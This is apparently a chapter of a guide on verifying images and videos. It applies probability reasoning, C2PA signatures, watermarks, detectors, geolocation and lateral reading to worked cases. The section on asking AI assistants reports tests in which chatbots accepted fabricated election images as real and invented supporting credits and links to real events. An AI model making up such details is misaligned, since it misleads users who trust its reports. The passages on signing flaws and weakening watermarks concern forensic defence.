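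This is why clips of mundane events keep most of their value as evidence. Suppose a guest posts a clip of the same candidate thanking the kitchen staff. A forger could make it just as easily, but hardly anyone would bother, so the agent puts the chance of a forgery being posted at 0.01%. The chance that a guest would post a genuine clip of such a moment is also low, perhaps 1%, so the likelihood ratio is still 100. If the agent already thought it 60% likely that the candidate had thanked the staff, the clip raises this to more than 99%.

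Whether a clip is dull depends on what someone could do with it. A video of a man buying coffee at 9:04 becomes important if he needs an alibi for that time. The cracked phone screens in Tan and colleagues' experiment would interest almost no one except a customer seeking a refund. Before treating a clip as safe, an agent therefore needs to ask who might benefit from its main subject or from any time, place or object it shows. Harris expects even automated fakery to favour people and subjects of broad interest, but if systems produce fakes regardless of subject, dull clips will lose value as evidence too.

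### When recordings are missing

The absence of a recording can also be evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the chance of finding no recording if the event happened, divided by the chance of finding none if it didn't.

Suppose someone reports that a gunman opened fire in a full football stadium this afternoon, and the agent finds no footage by the evening. There would have been tens of thousands of phones in the stands, so the agent might estimate a 2% chance of finding no footage if the shooting was real. If there was no shooting, the chance of finding no footage is about 99%, since somebody might still have faked some. The likelihood ratio is roughly 1 to 50, so if the agent had given the report a 50% chance of being true, that probability falls to about 2%.

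At the private dinner, by contrast, 70% of real slurs would leave no clip. If no clip had surfaced, the ratio would have been about 0.7, and the agent's estimate would have fallen only from 2% to 1.4%. Missing footage is strong evidence against an event only when the agent had good reason to expect footage.

An agent can easily overestimate how much footage it should find of a real event. The authorities may have shut down the internet or seized phones, witnesses may be afraid to post, and people may share footage only in private groups or in a language the agent didn't search. If any of these makes it 80% likely that the agent would find nothing even after a real shooting, the ratio is about 0.8 and the absence means very little. The amount of footage to expect also depends on the subject. Few people at the Iranian school would have been pointing a camera at the sky when the missile arrived,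 so a lack of other videos of its approach is little evidence of whose missile it was. A complete lack of footage of the aftermath would be much harder to reconcile with a strike that killed more than 150 people.

A clip can be weaker evidence when other recordings are missing. If only one video of the stadium shooting appears, the agent has to assess the video and the absence of others together. A real shooting might leave exactly one video 1% of the time, and a hoaxer might post a single video 0.5% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.

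The same reasoning can support a recording. Diamantis and colleagues note that during the 2024 US election campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of the large crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. If there had been no crowd, people at the event could have photographed the empty space. The lack of such pictures would count against his claim, because many people there had cameras and his supporters had a strong reason to circulate them.

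### Denials and the liar's dividend

The mayoral candidate will probably say that the clip is a deepfake. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when any recording might be fake, which is that they can more easily avoid accountability for something true. Politicians were dismissing real recordings as fake before good fakes were common. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, cite Jim Fouts, an American mayor who dismissed recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them.

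Schiff and colleagues tested whether such claims work. In five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, they showed 15,287 American adults one of four real incidents in which a politician had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some participants read a report and others watched the video. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false or the video as a deepfake. Some statements stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, while others blamed political opponents.

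After written reports, false claims that stressed uncertainty increased support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and those that blamed opponents increased it by 0.21. These are moderate effects for a single statement. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Supporters of the rival party also became more favourable towards the politician.

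Against video, the claims produced no significant gain in support in three of the four comparisons. The exception was a statement blaming opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this, including the recent midterm elections and growing awareness of deepfakes. In the first video experiment, 22% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 8% in the second. Since both experiments came before cheap, convincing video generators, they are weak evidence that a denial would still fail against video today.

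The effect on belief is less certain than the effect on support. In one experiment that used only written reports, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. That experiment asked whether the politician "really said" the words, while earlier ones asked a vaguer question and found no significant change. In another experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the gain in support, though the gain had been small. Every incident was real, so the experiments can't show whether people would believe an honest politician who denounced an actual fake.

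A bare denial should change an agent's estimate very little, because guilty and innocent people both have reason to make one. Suppose that 95% of innocent candidates would call the clip fake, and so would 80% of guilty ones. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 80, or about 1.2, in favour of innocence. If forging is hard, it lowers the probability that the candidate used the slur from 92% to 91%. If forging is easy, it lowers it from 17% to 15%. An agent would be wrong to treat the denial as a sign of guilt. It would also be wrong to drop the story because of the denial, which is the mistake that the liar's dividend depends on.

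With the same figures, silence is more informative than a denial. Only 5% of innocent candidates fail to deny the clip, compared with 20% of guilty ones, so a missing denial has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of guilt. This holds only if the candidate has seen the clip and had time to answer. An admission is even stronger evidence of guilt, since few people falsely confess to something that could end their careers.

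A denial can also contain details that the agent can check. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, tried to discredit images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. His word alone was worth little, but an agent could look for copies of the disputed pictures from before 2017. Any copies it found would be strong evidence that those pictures didn't show the 2017 events, whether or not the agent trusted Dastis.

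### The limits of the calculation

The arithmetic is exact, but the agent has to estimate the inputs because nobody has measured how often people forge recordings of mayoral candidates at private dinners. A result of 16.9% would look far more precise than the guesses behind it. The result also depends heavily on the prior, as the following figures show.

| Prior | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 100 | Likelihood ratio 600 |
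|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 33% | 75% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

Two people with different priors can therefore agree on how strong a clip is as evidence and still disagree about what happened. The agent should state its prior and the basis for it, so that a user who knows more about the candidate can correct it. The agent also has to set its prior without using the clip. If it starts at 10% because of rumours the clip set off, it counts the same evidence twice.

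Forgers will prefer to target a candidate whom people already suspect of racism, because the clip will be easier to believe. The facts that raise the prior therefore also raise the chance of a forgery, and an agent that adjusts only the prior will trust the clip too much.

People can also mislead by choosing which genuine recordings to release. Iran has an interest in publishing a video that seems to show an American missile and in withholding one that doesn't. The agent therefore needs to estimate how likely Iran was to publish such a video if the missile was American, and how likely if it wasn't. If those estimates are 60% and 20%, allowing for forged or misattributed footage, the likelihood ratio is 3. That raises a 50% probability that the missile was American to 75%, which is far from settling who was responsible.

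Because of these limits, an agent should work with ranges instead of single numbers. For the clip of the slur, when forgery is easy, it might put the prior between 1% and 5%, the chance that a real slur would produce a clip between 10% and 50%, and the chance of a forgery between 1% and 5%. The probability that the slur was real is then 2% under the least favourable combination and 72% under the most favourable. The agent can honestly report only that the clip raises this probability but doesn't settle the question.

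The agent can see where more work would help by varying one input at a time and holding the other two at their original values. The result ranges from 11% to 38% when the forgery estimate varies, from 9% to 34% when the prior varies, and from 6% to 25% when the estimate for a genuine clip varies. So the agent would learn most by finding out how likely this clip is to be a forgery, starting by examining the file.

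## Examining the file: signatures, watermarks and detectors

An agent can look for a signed record of a file's history, look for a hidden mark left by an AI generator, and run a program that estimates from the pixels or sound whether the file is synthetic. These checks usually take seconds and cost little, so an agent can run all of them. They can't show what event a recording captures, so genuine footage of a different strike would pass them all even with a false caption.

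### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signed records, which are often marketed as Content Credentials. A photojournalist, for example, might use a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera runs the photograph through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a matching hash.
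2. The camera writes a record containing the hash, the camera model, the time and other details.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored inside the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. A certificate from a trusted authority links the public key to the manufacturer.
4. The photographer crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program writes a new record that lists the crop, includes the earlier record and contains a hash of the cropped file. It then signs this record with its own key. Each further edit adds another record, which builds up an edit history.
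5. Anyone who receives the file can run a checking program. It recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the latest record, tests the signatures, and looks up whether the certificates come from trusted authorities and are still in force.

A valid result shows that someone with access to the key signed this record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true. The checking program also can't recalculate the hash of the uncropped photograph, because the cropped file doesn't contain the full image, so the agent has to rely on the editing program for that step.

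AI generators can sign their output too, so a valid signature on a synthetic image may only confirm which company's system made it. An agent therefore has to read the signed record and can't treat a "valid" result as evidence that a recording is genuine.

### Signed fakes

A camera signs whatever its sensor captures, including a synthetic video playing on a good monitor. Everything in the signed record would then be true, since that camera did take that picture at that time. Some cameras record depth, which would reveal a flat screen where there should be a street. Without depth data, the agent can look for reflections, screen patterns or an implausible focusing distance, though a careful forger can avoid most of these.

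A flaw in the camera can let a forger get a synthetic image signed without photographing a screen. In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could combine several raw images, including one from a camera without C2PA, and sign the result as authentic. Adam Horshack, who discovered the flaw, used it to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the synthetic one, so it had none of the reflections or patterns that a photographed screen might leave.

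Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Nikon also revoked all its C2PA certificates and warned that the credentials could no longer serve as proof of provenance, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Photographers who had used the service honestly therefore lost their proof too. Even after the revocation, other verification sites still accepted the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

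A stolen key could do more damage than a faulty camera, because the thief could sign any number of files on an ordinary computer until someone noticed. An agent should therefore use a checking program that looks up revoked certificates, and search for known flaws in the camera model named in the record. If it finds one, it should treat the file as unsigned rather than fake, since most Z6III owners were presumably taking real photographs.

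Signatures are useful despite these failures. A forger who can make a clip for a dollar also needs either a certified camera and a convincing way to film a screen, or a flaw that nobody has fixed. Few forgers will go to that trouble over a damaged parcel, but a government might to influence who is blamed for a missile strike.

### Missing and broken records

Most recordings that reach an agent will have no signed record. Many cameras and phones don't produce one, and people lose records by taking screenshots, converting files or uploading them to sites that discard such data. The standard makes tampering evident, but according to C2PA's own explainer, as summarised in TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, anyone can remove the data.

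A missing record is therefore very weak evidence that a file is synthetic. Suppose 3% of genuine clips arrive with a valid camera record and no fakes do. The likelihood ratio of a missing record is then 97 to 100, which barely changes the odds. An agent that demanded a signature would reject nearly all genuine footage, including footage from witnesses with old phones or good reasons to hide their identity. But if a news agency signs every photograph it publishes, an unsigned picture under its name deserves a closer look, starting with the copy on the agency's own site.

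C2PA also has a way to recover lost records. The hash is a "hard binding", which ties the record to one exact file. A "soft binding", such as an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance, can survive changes to the file. If a publisher has stored the record elsewhere, the agent may be able to find it through the soft binding. A match links the file to the record, but the agent still has to compare the two versions, because someone may have altered the picture after the publisher stored the record.

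A broken signature means the file no longer matches its record or someone altered the record. A forger may have changed a face or attached a record from another photograph, but a website may also have compressed the picture without updating the record. The agent should find out which part of the check failed and look for an earlier copy with an intact signature. Comparing the two copies would show whether the picture was only compressed or its content was changed, for example by adding a missile. Until then, the broken signature is no evidence that the file is authentic and only slight evidence that it isn't.

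### Labelling laws in California and the European Union

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the state's plan for online media is to label all AI-generated content as fake, label much of the real content as real, and display both labels prominently. California enacted its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and the first duties took effect on 2 August 2026 for companies with more than one million monthly users. SB 1000, an amendment enacted on 30 September, removed that threshold with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the current rules.

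Anyone who produces a publicly accessible generator of images, video or audio must, as far as technically feasible, embed a hidden disclosure in its output. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and version, and the time, and be extremely difficult to remove. Since the amendment, it must also indicate whether the system created or altered the content, which will help an agent tell a complete fabrication from an edited real photograph. Cropping, resizing and colour changes count as minor modifications and don't require a disclosure. The amendment also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label, so an agent can't expect to see one.

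Providers must also offer a free tool that checks a file for their own disclosures. The tool must accept uploaded files or web addresses, and people must be able to use it without visiting the provider's website, so developers should be able to connect agents to it. Providers may limit access to prevent misuse.

From January 2027, California law will require large online platforms to detect embedded provenance data and show it to users, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. From January 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders must let users add a hidden disclosure to what they capture, under the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*. Signed genuine recordings may become much more common after that, but older devices will remain in use for years.

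The European Union's AI Act introduced similar duties on 2 August 2026 and also covers synthetic text, which California's law leaves out. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, every provider in the EU had until 2 December to make its content detectable in some way, but only the 82 companies that signed the relevant part of a code of practice agreed to build a detector.

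Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked compliance at 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok, and found it poor. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Of the others, only one had a tool that recognised all the images its own generator had made. An agent that gets a negative result from one of these tools may therefore still be looking at an image made by that company's generator.

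### How watermarks work and fail

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when someone strips the data attached to the file. Google's SynthID is a well-known example. Developers typically build an image watermark by training two neural networks together. One makes changes across the image that are too small for people to notice, and the other learns to detect them. During training, they crop, compress and recolour the marked images so the second network learns to find the pattern in damaged copies. Audio watermarks alter the sound in ways listeners can't hear, and text watermarks slightly shift which words a model chooses.

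The detecting network produces a score, and the developers choose how high it must be to count as a match. A lower threshold finds more damaged watermarks but also flags more unmarked files. With a well-chosen threshold, false matches can be very rare, so a clear match is strong evidence that the provider's system generated or altered the file.

A watermark match may not show how much of a recording the AI system changed. A witness might use an AI editor to brighten a genuine photograph of the school, and the editor might mark the whole image. Someone who wanted to discredit the photograph could also add a mark, either by passing it through such an editor or by imitating the pattern. Their false claim that the photograph is fake, an example of the liar's dividend, would then seem to have technical proof. When an agent finds a watermark on an important recording, it should look for an older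 copy without one and compare the two before concluding that the event was invented.

Finding no watermark shows much less. The forger may have used a generator that adds no mark, or an open model with the marking step removed. One company's tool may be unable to read another company's marks. Forgers can also weaken a mark by compressing the file heavily, adding noise or having another model redraw the image. California has banned the deletion of digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), but an anonymous forger abroad runs little risk of being punished under the ban.

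Finding no mark is only weak evidence that a file is genuine. Suppose 40% of the fakes an agent might meet come from generators whose marks it can read, and 90% of those marks survive until the file arrives. The agent will find a mark on 36% of fakes and none on the other 64%. If genuine files almost never carry a mark, finding none has a likelihood ratio of 100 to 64, or about 1.6, in favour of a genuine file. This would raise a 50% probability that the file is genuine to 61%. The evidence would be stronger if the agent could read most generators' marks, and weaker if a skilled forger was likely to have chosen an unmarked generator.

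### Detectors in the laboratory and in real use

Statistical detectors work without the cooperation of a generator's developers. They are trained on large collections of genuine and synthetic files to recognize patterns that separate the two, such as unusual noise in an image or breathing that doesn't fit the speech. A detector usually gives a score, which an agent or the agent's developers then turn into a verdict.

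Detectors often do very well on files like those in their training data and much worse on what people share. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a test that Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated during 2024, in 52 languages. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than in earlier laboratory tests. After a drop that large, even a detector with a perfect laboratory score would have little or no advantage over guessing.

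Commercial detectors, and open-source ones that the researchers retrained on the new material, did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. The collection predates the generators of 2026, so these results don't measure how well current detectors handle current fakes. They are strong evidence that laboratory scores are a poor guide to performance on material from social media. Shared files have usually been compressed several times, and some fakes alter only a few seconds of a genuine recording. New generators also leave patterns that weren't in a detector's training data, which fits Farid's report in 2026 that deepfakes now evade tools he built.

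Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. An insurer runs it on 10,000 photographs, of which 2% are fake. It flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine photographs. Only about 27% of the 670 flagged photographs are fake, so rejecting every flagged claim would mostly turn away honest customers.

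If half of the photographs are fake, the same detector flags 4,500 fakes and 250 genuine photographs, so a positive result is right about 95% of the time. Negative results become less reliable as fakes become more common. When 2% of the photographs are fake, about 0.2% of those that pass are fake, and this rises to nearly 10% when half are fake.

The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases. A positive result is 18 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine file (90% against 5%), and a negative result is 9.5 times as likely for a genuine file as for a fake (95% against 10%). The agent supplies the base rate separately, using the odds calculation from the previous section. If, for illustration, the detector caught only 70% of fakes on material from social media and wrongly flagged 20% of genuine files, the ratios would fall to 3.5 for a positive result and about 2.7 for a negative one.

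When forgery was easy, the clip left a 17% probability that the mayoral candidate had used the slur. With these weaker ratios, a negative detector result would raise that to about 35%, and a positive one would lower it to about 6%. Neither result would justify publishing the accusation or announcing that the clip was forged.

A detector's published error rates come from tests on fakes that weren't designed to beat it. If a forger has already tested the file against the detector, a negative result is almost no evidence that the file is authentic. Three detectors trained on similar files don't provide three independent pieces of evidence. An agent should prefer a detector tested on recent material of the same kind, at a similar level of compression, and should report the detector's name and version with the result.

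### Asking an AI assistant

Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real, and an agent does something similar when it looks at an image and trusts its own impression. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested this between February and August 2026. Its researchers used AI tools to make false election material, including an image of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a fake federal memo about ineligible voters. They then showed the material to chatbots and asked whether it was authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots got it wrong, even for images they had made themselves.

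Some chatbots invented supporting details for synthetic images. Larry Norden, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that chatbots linked the images to real events and credited them to real people. A user might assume the chatbot had found such a credit by searching for the image's source. The same chatbots firmly rejected written false claims about elections, so a model that handles written misinformation well may still accept misinformation in a fabricated image.

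*Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that when the researchers retested the chatbots after California's law took effect, the chatbots in general still failed to spot synthetic images, and most weren't checking for the required labels. Norden said that only Gemini read the data attached to the images, and that this improved its answers. Gemini also reported what it had found and told users to look for other evidence when the data was inconclusive. Its improvement suggests that developers could fix part of the problem by having models check for labels before they answer.

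The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported similar failures that August. It asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and multiple models gave it misinformation both before and after it had published articles on that material. A model may therefore not find or use an accurate article even when one is online.

Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes an earlier test of the AI summaries in Google's image search, in which the charity searched for stills from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, the summaries failed to recognise inauthentic content or made other false claims. They also changed when the charity repeated the same search. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* reports that, after an attack on a train in England, one summary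 claimed without evidence that a fake image was a still from a BBC report.

One explanation is that models learn to imitate images but can't judge whether an imitation is real. Rossine Fallorina of the nonprofit Sigla Research Center gave this explanation to the news agency AFP after Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both accepted as real a protest image made with Gemini (RNZ, 2025). It is probably too broad, since frontier models have beaten young adults at detecting synthetic portraits. A model can be good at judging one kind of image and poor at another, and users can't tell from its tone which kind they have given it.

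The Brennan Center's test used fakes, so like Schlichtkrull's experiment it couldn't reveal excessive doubt about genuine material. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed seven chatbots ten genuine news photographs and asked whether each one was real and where and when it was taken. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* concluded that the tools often get such questions wrong. An agent should therefore treat its own impression of an image as the output of a detector with unknown error rates. It should use that impression to decide what to check next and give it almost no weight in the verdict.

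### How far each result should change a belief

The Iranian video will probably arrive without a signed record, because people will have copied and reposted it many times. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% chance that the file is synthetic, finds no watermark, and runs a detector that doesn't flag it. The illustrative ratios above, 1.6 and 2.7, raise the chance that the file is genuine to about 81%. That is probably too high, because the two checks may miss the same fakes, and a government's forger would be more likely than most to test the video against them before releasing it.

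The table covers only whether a file is synthetic or altered. Its figures come from the examples above, so an agent that has error rates for the kind of file it is examining should use those instead.

| Result | What it shows | What could mislead the agent | How far to change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | The file matches a record signed with a trusted key | A filmed screen, a flawed camera or a stolen key | A lot towards genuine if the record shows a camera capture with no AI edits; a lot towards synthetic if it names an AI generator as the source |
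| Broken signature | The file or its record changed after signing | Ordinary compression or a software error | Slightly towards altered, until the agent knows what changed |
| No signed record | Very little | Most genuine files have none | Hardly at all, unless the supposed source signs everything |
| Watermark found | A particular company's system probably made or altered the file | A minor AI edit, or a mark added to discredit a genuine file | A lot towards synthetic or altered, but less towards the event being invented |
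| No watermark found | The tool didn't recognise a mark | An unmarked generator, a removed mark or a poor tool | Slightly towards genuine (a ratio of about 1.6) |
| Detector positive | The file resembles known synthetic media | Compression, unfamiliar material or a low base rate of fakes | Moderately towards synthetic (18 at the better error rates, 3.5 at the weaker ones) |
| Detector negative | The detector found no familiar signs of generation | A new generator, or a forger who tested the file first | Moderately towards genuine (9.5 at the better error rates, 2.7 at the weaker ones) |

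## Establishing who made a recording, where and when

CBS News' *How to spot misinformation* describes a video on X that was presented as a destructive earthquake in Taiwan but showed a controlled demolition in China. Only the caption was false, so checking the file would not have revealed the deception. To catch cases like this, an agent has to find out where a recording came from.

First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a guide for journalists last updated in 2019, divides the work into five checks:

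- Earliest version, which First Draft calls provenance: is this the original item or a copy?
- Source: who captured it?
- Date: when did they capture it?
- Location: where were they?
- Motivation: why did they capture it or post it?

Verifiers look for the original first because the account, date and place attached to a copy may have nothing to do with the event. Even before that, First Draft recommends asking whether the event happened. If a video shows long queues at Chicago's O'Hare airport, a verifier can start by looking for reports of trouble there. In the school case, nobody disputes that a missile struck, so the agent can go straight to checking whether the Iranian video shows that strike.

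The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is a more demanding guide for investigators whose findings may reach a court. Investigators following it examine the source, the file and the content, then check whether the three are consistent.

### Finding the earliest copy

A reverse image search looks for copies of a picture or others that match it. For a video, the agent searches with still frames, starting with the first, because many sites use it as the preview image. The agent should try several search engines, since each covers different sites. First Draft recommends TinEye for sorting results by date and Yandex for finding mirrored images.

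A copy of a recording from before an event proves that the recording doesn't show that event. If the Iranian video was already online in 2023, it can't show a strike in February 2026. The agent needs to confirm the date of the earlier copy, because website owners can change the dates on their own pages. A copy that an independent web archive saved at the time is better evidence.

Finding no earlier copy shows much less than finding one. It makes recycled footage less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish a clip someone generated yesterday from one a witness filmed yesterday. OHCHR advises investigators to write "first copy found online" instead of "first copy online", because someone may have deleted the original or shared it privately before it appeared in public.

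A newer problem is that video generators can start a fake clip from the opening frame of a real video, as in Shykula and colleagues' hardest fakes. An agent that searches with that frame could find the genuine source and wrongly conclude that the whole clip is real. It should therefore search with frames from throughout the clip and compare the clip with the source all the way to the end.

### Finding the person who filmed it

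The person who posts a recording is often not the one who made it. In First Draft's example, an eyewitness in Cairo films an event and sends the video to a friend in Paris, who posts it. The friend can confirm receiving the video but not what happened in Cairo.

To tell the two apart, an agent can look at the account's other posts. Someone who claims to have filmed the missile should probably have posted from that part of Iran before, or have some reason to be there. The agent can also search for the same username on other sites and for contact details. First Draft wants verifiers to speak to the person before identifying them. An agent often can't do this, but it can give its user the contact details and suggest what to ask.

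The most useful thing the user can ask for is the original file. Cameras store the time, the device and sometimes the coordinates in a file, and most social media sites remove this data when the file is uploaded. First Draft thought that only the most sophisticated fraudsters would falsify such data, but free programs can rewrite it in seconds, so it isn't enough evidence on its own. The user can also ask for any footage taken just before and after the recording. A real witness will often have some, and a forger would have to make more that matched.

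Sometimes the agent will never learn who filmed a recording. OHCHR says this is not generally critical, because investigators can authenticate an item in other ways. The agent should avoid identifying people by their faces. OHCHR warns that untrained people who try this can be inaccurate or prejudiced, and recommends leaving it to forensic experts.

### Fixing the place

Verifiers work out where a recording was made by ruling out places. Georgia Tech describes how Radu Casapu, a master's student, did this with a photograph of a road. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The road signs were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

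This kind of reasoning produces a candidate location, which the agent then has to check against maps, street-level photographs and satellite images. A single feature proves little because many towns have a water tower or a blue-domed mosque. A match is much stronger when several features are in the right positions relative to one another. The satellite image also has to be from the right period, since a war or a storm can quickly change a landscape. If the agent can't find the place, that is no reason to call the recording fake, because many genuine clips show only a wall and some sky.

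A match rules out footage from elsewhere but not a fabrication, because a forger can start with a real photograph of the street. Details that the forger couldn't have copied are better evidence. Suppose the Iranian video shows a collapsed corner of the school, and a satellite image published two days later shows the same damage. Unless a forger had seen the damaged building or other pictures of it, they would have had to guess which corner fell.

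The agent also has to check what a video is claimed to show separately from where and when it was filmed. Even if the video shows the right school on the right day, identifying the missile still takes knowledge of weapons.

### Fixing the time

The time of the first upload shows only the latest moment at which someone could have made the recording. Shadows can narrow it down. On level ground, an upright object and its shadow give the sun's elevation, which is its angle above the horizon:

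tan(elevation) = height of object / length of shadow

If a two-metre post casts a two-metre shadow, the sun is 45° above the horizon. In a town at 30° north on 28 February, the sun is at that height about 1 hour 40 minutes before and after solar noon, when it is highest. The shadow points roughly north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon, so the agent can tell which of the two times is right once it has matched the street to a map.

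Free tools such as SunCalc calculate the sun's position, but the agent has to supply the measurements. If it misjudges a shadow's length by a tenth, its estimate of the time will be off by 20 minutes or more. The sun follows almost the same path on 14 October as on 28 February, so the agent can't distinguish a February strike from an October one by shadows alone.

Other records can help narrow down when a recording was made. Weather archives may show that it rained all day on a possible date, and leaves, crops or clothing may fit only one season. The agent can also look for things with a known date, such as an election poster or a building that was still under construction. A clear conflict between the recording and these records is usually more informative than agreement, because a careful forger can look up the weather. But the agent should check its own measurements before it treats a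 conflict as evidence of forgery.

### Asking why someone posted it

First Draft's chapter on motivation is its shortest, because verifiers can almost never confirm why someone made a recording. They can ask whether the person filming was there by chance or went to film from a particular point of view, and whether that person works for a government or campaigns for a cause. The answers help an agent decide how thoroughly to check a recording, but they can't show whether it is genuine. For example, Iran had an obvious reason to publish its video, but it would have had the same reason if the video had been real.

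To learn who someone works for, an agent has to look beyond what they say about themselves.

### Lateral reading

Fact-checkers who land on an unfamiliar website often leave it almost immediately and open new tabs to see what others say about its owner. This is called lateral reading, in contrast to reading down the page. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students. Participants worked on live websites, could search anywhere and described their thinking aloud.

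In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students had up to ten minutes to judge two sites on school bullying. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, which split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often said both were reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the College.

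Scored from 0 to 2 on the accuracy of their conclusions about the College, fact-checkers averaged 2, historians 0.7 and students 0.16. The fact-checkers left the College's opening page after an average of 32 seconds. Many of the historians stayed to study the article and were impressed by its references, its scientific layout and the doctor's name on it. A language model can now produce all of these in seconds.

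Another task used minimumwage.com, which presented itself as a project of a nonpartisan research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute. One fact-checker looked at the article for six seconds, found the institute's name and searched for it elsewhere. Within little more than two minutes, she learned that a *New York Times* reporter had visited the institute and seen no sign of an office. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six historians also did so, in about six minutes, as did 40% of the students, in about seven.

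The groups were small, and fact-checkers do this for a living, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of their experience. But two historians also left the sites quickly and recognised the College's agenda, which suggests that the method matters. The fact-checkers also got full marks for their conclusions about the Academy, so they weren't simply suspicious of everything.

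An agent can read laterally, checking what other sites say about a source, much faster than a person can, if its developers have it search for the author before it summarises the page. But it can also search carelessly, as one historian did when she got a whole page of results from the organisation she was investigating. To check a recording, the agent would search for the account that posted it and exclude pages the account's owner controls.

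### A verification from first sight to verdict

In November 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories examined short videos of robots fighting with flames, saws and hammers. Its *Prebunk* (2026) covers several of them, including one that the Facebook page RoboSlam posted on 13 November.

1. At first sight, the arena had safety glass and barriers, much like those on the television shows *Robot Wars* and *BattleBots*. The clip could have been a broadcast, a recording by a spectator or a fabrication.
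2. Facebook's record of the page's owner gave its location as Sri Lanka. This made it less likely that the page belonged to either show, but it could still have copied their footage.
3. A notice beside the date said that the post contained AI content. That counted against an untouched broadcast, though such a notice could also refer to a minor edit of a real fight.
4. The corner of the video carried the visible watermark of an AI tool, Dola AI. Together with the notice, it left little reason to think that a camera had recorded the fight.
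5. Lead Stories found similar clips on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The YouTube and TikTok examples also had AI labels, so RoboSlam's clip was part of a wider genre and probably not a mislabelled broadcast.

Lead Stories concluded that many of these videos were AI-generated and didn't show real competitions. It also linked to archived copies of the posts, so readers can repeat the checks even if the owners delete the originals.

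The case was easy because the people who posted the clips hardly hid how they had made them. If someone had cropped out the watermark and reposted the clip without the notice, the verifier would have needed outside records. RoboSlam's caption named one robot Golden Executioner, and a real tournament would probably have produced an entry list, a venue booking and videos from other spectators. The Iranian video is harder still, because the agent would also need to establish which street it was filmed on and at what hour.

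### What agents do well and badly

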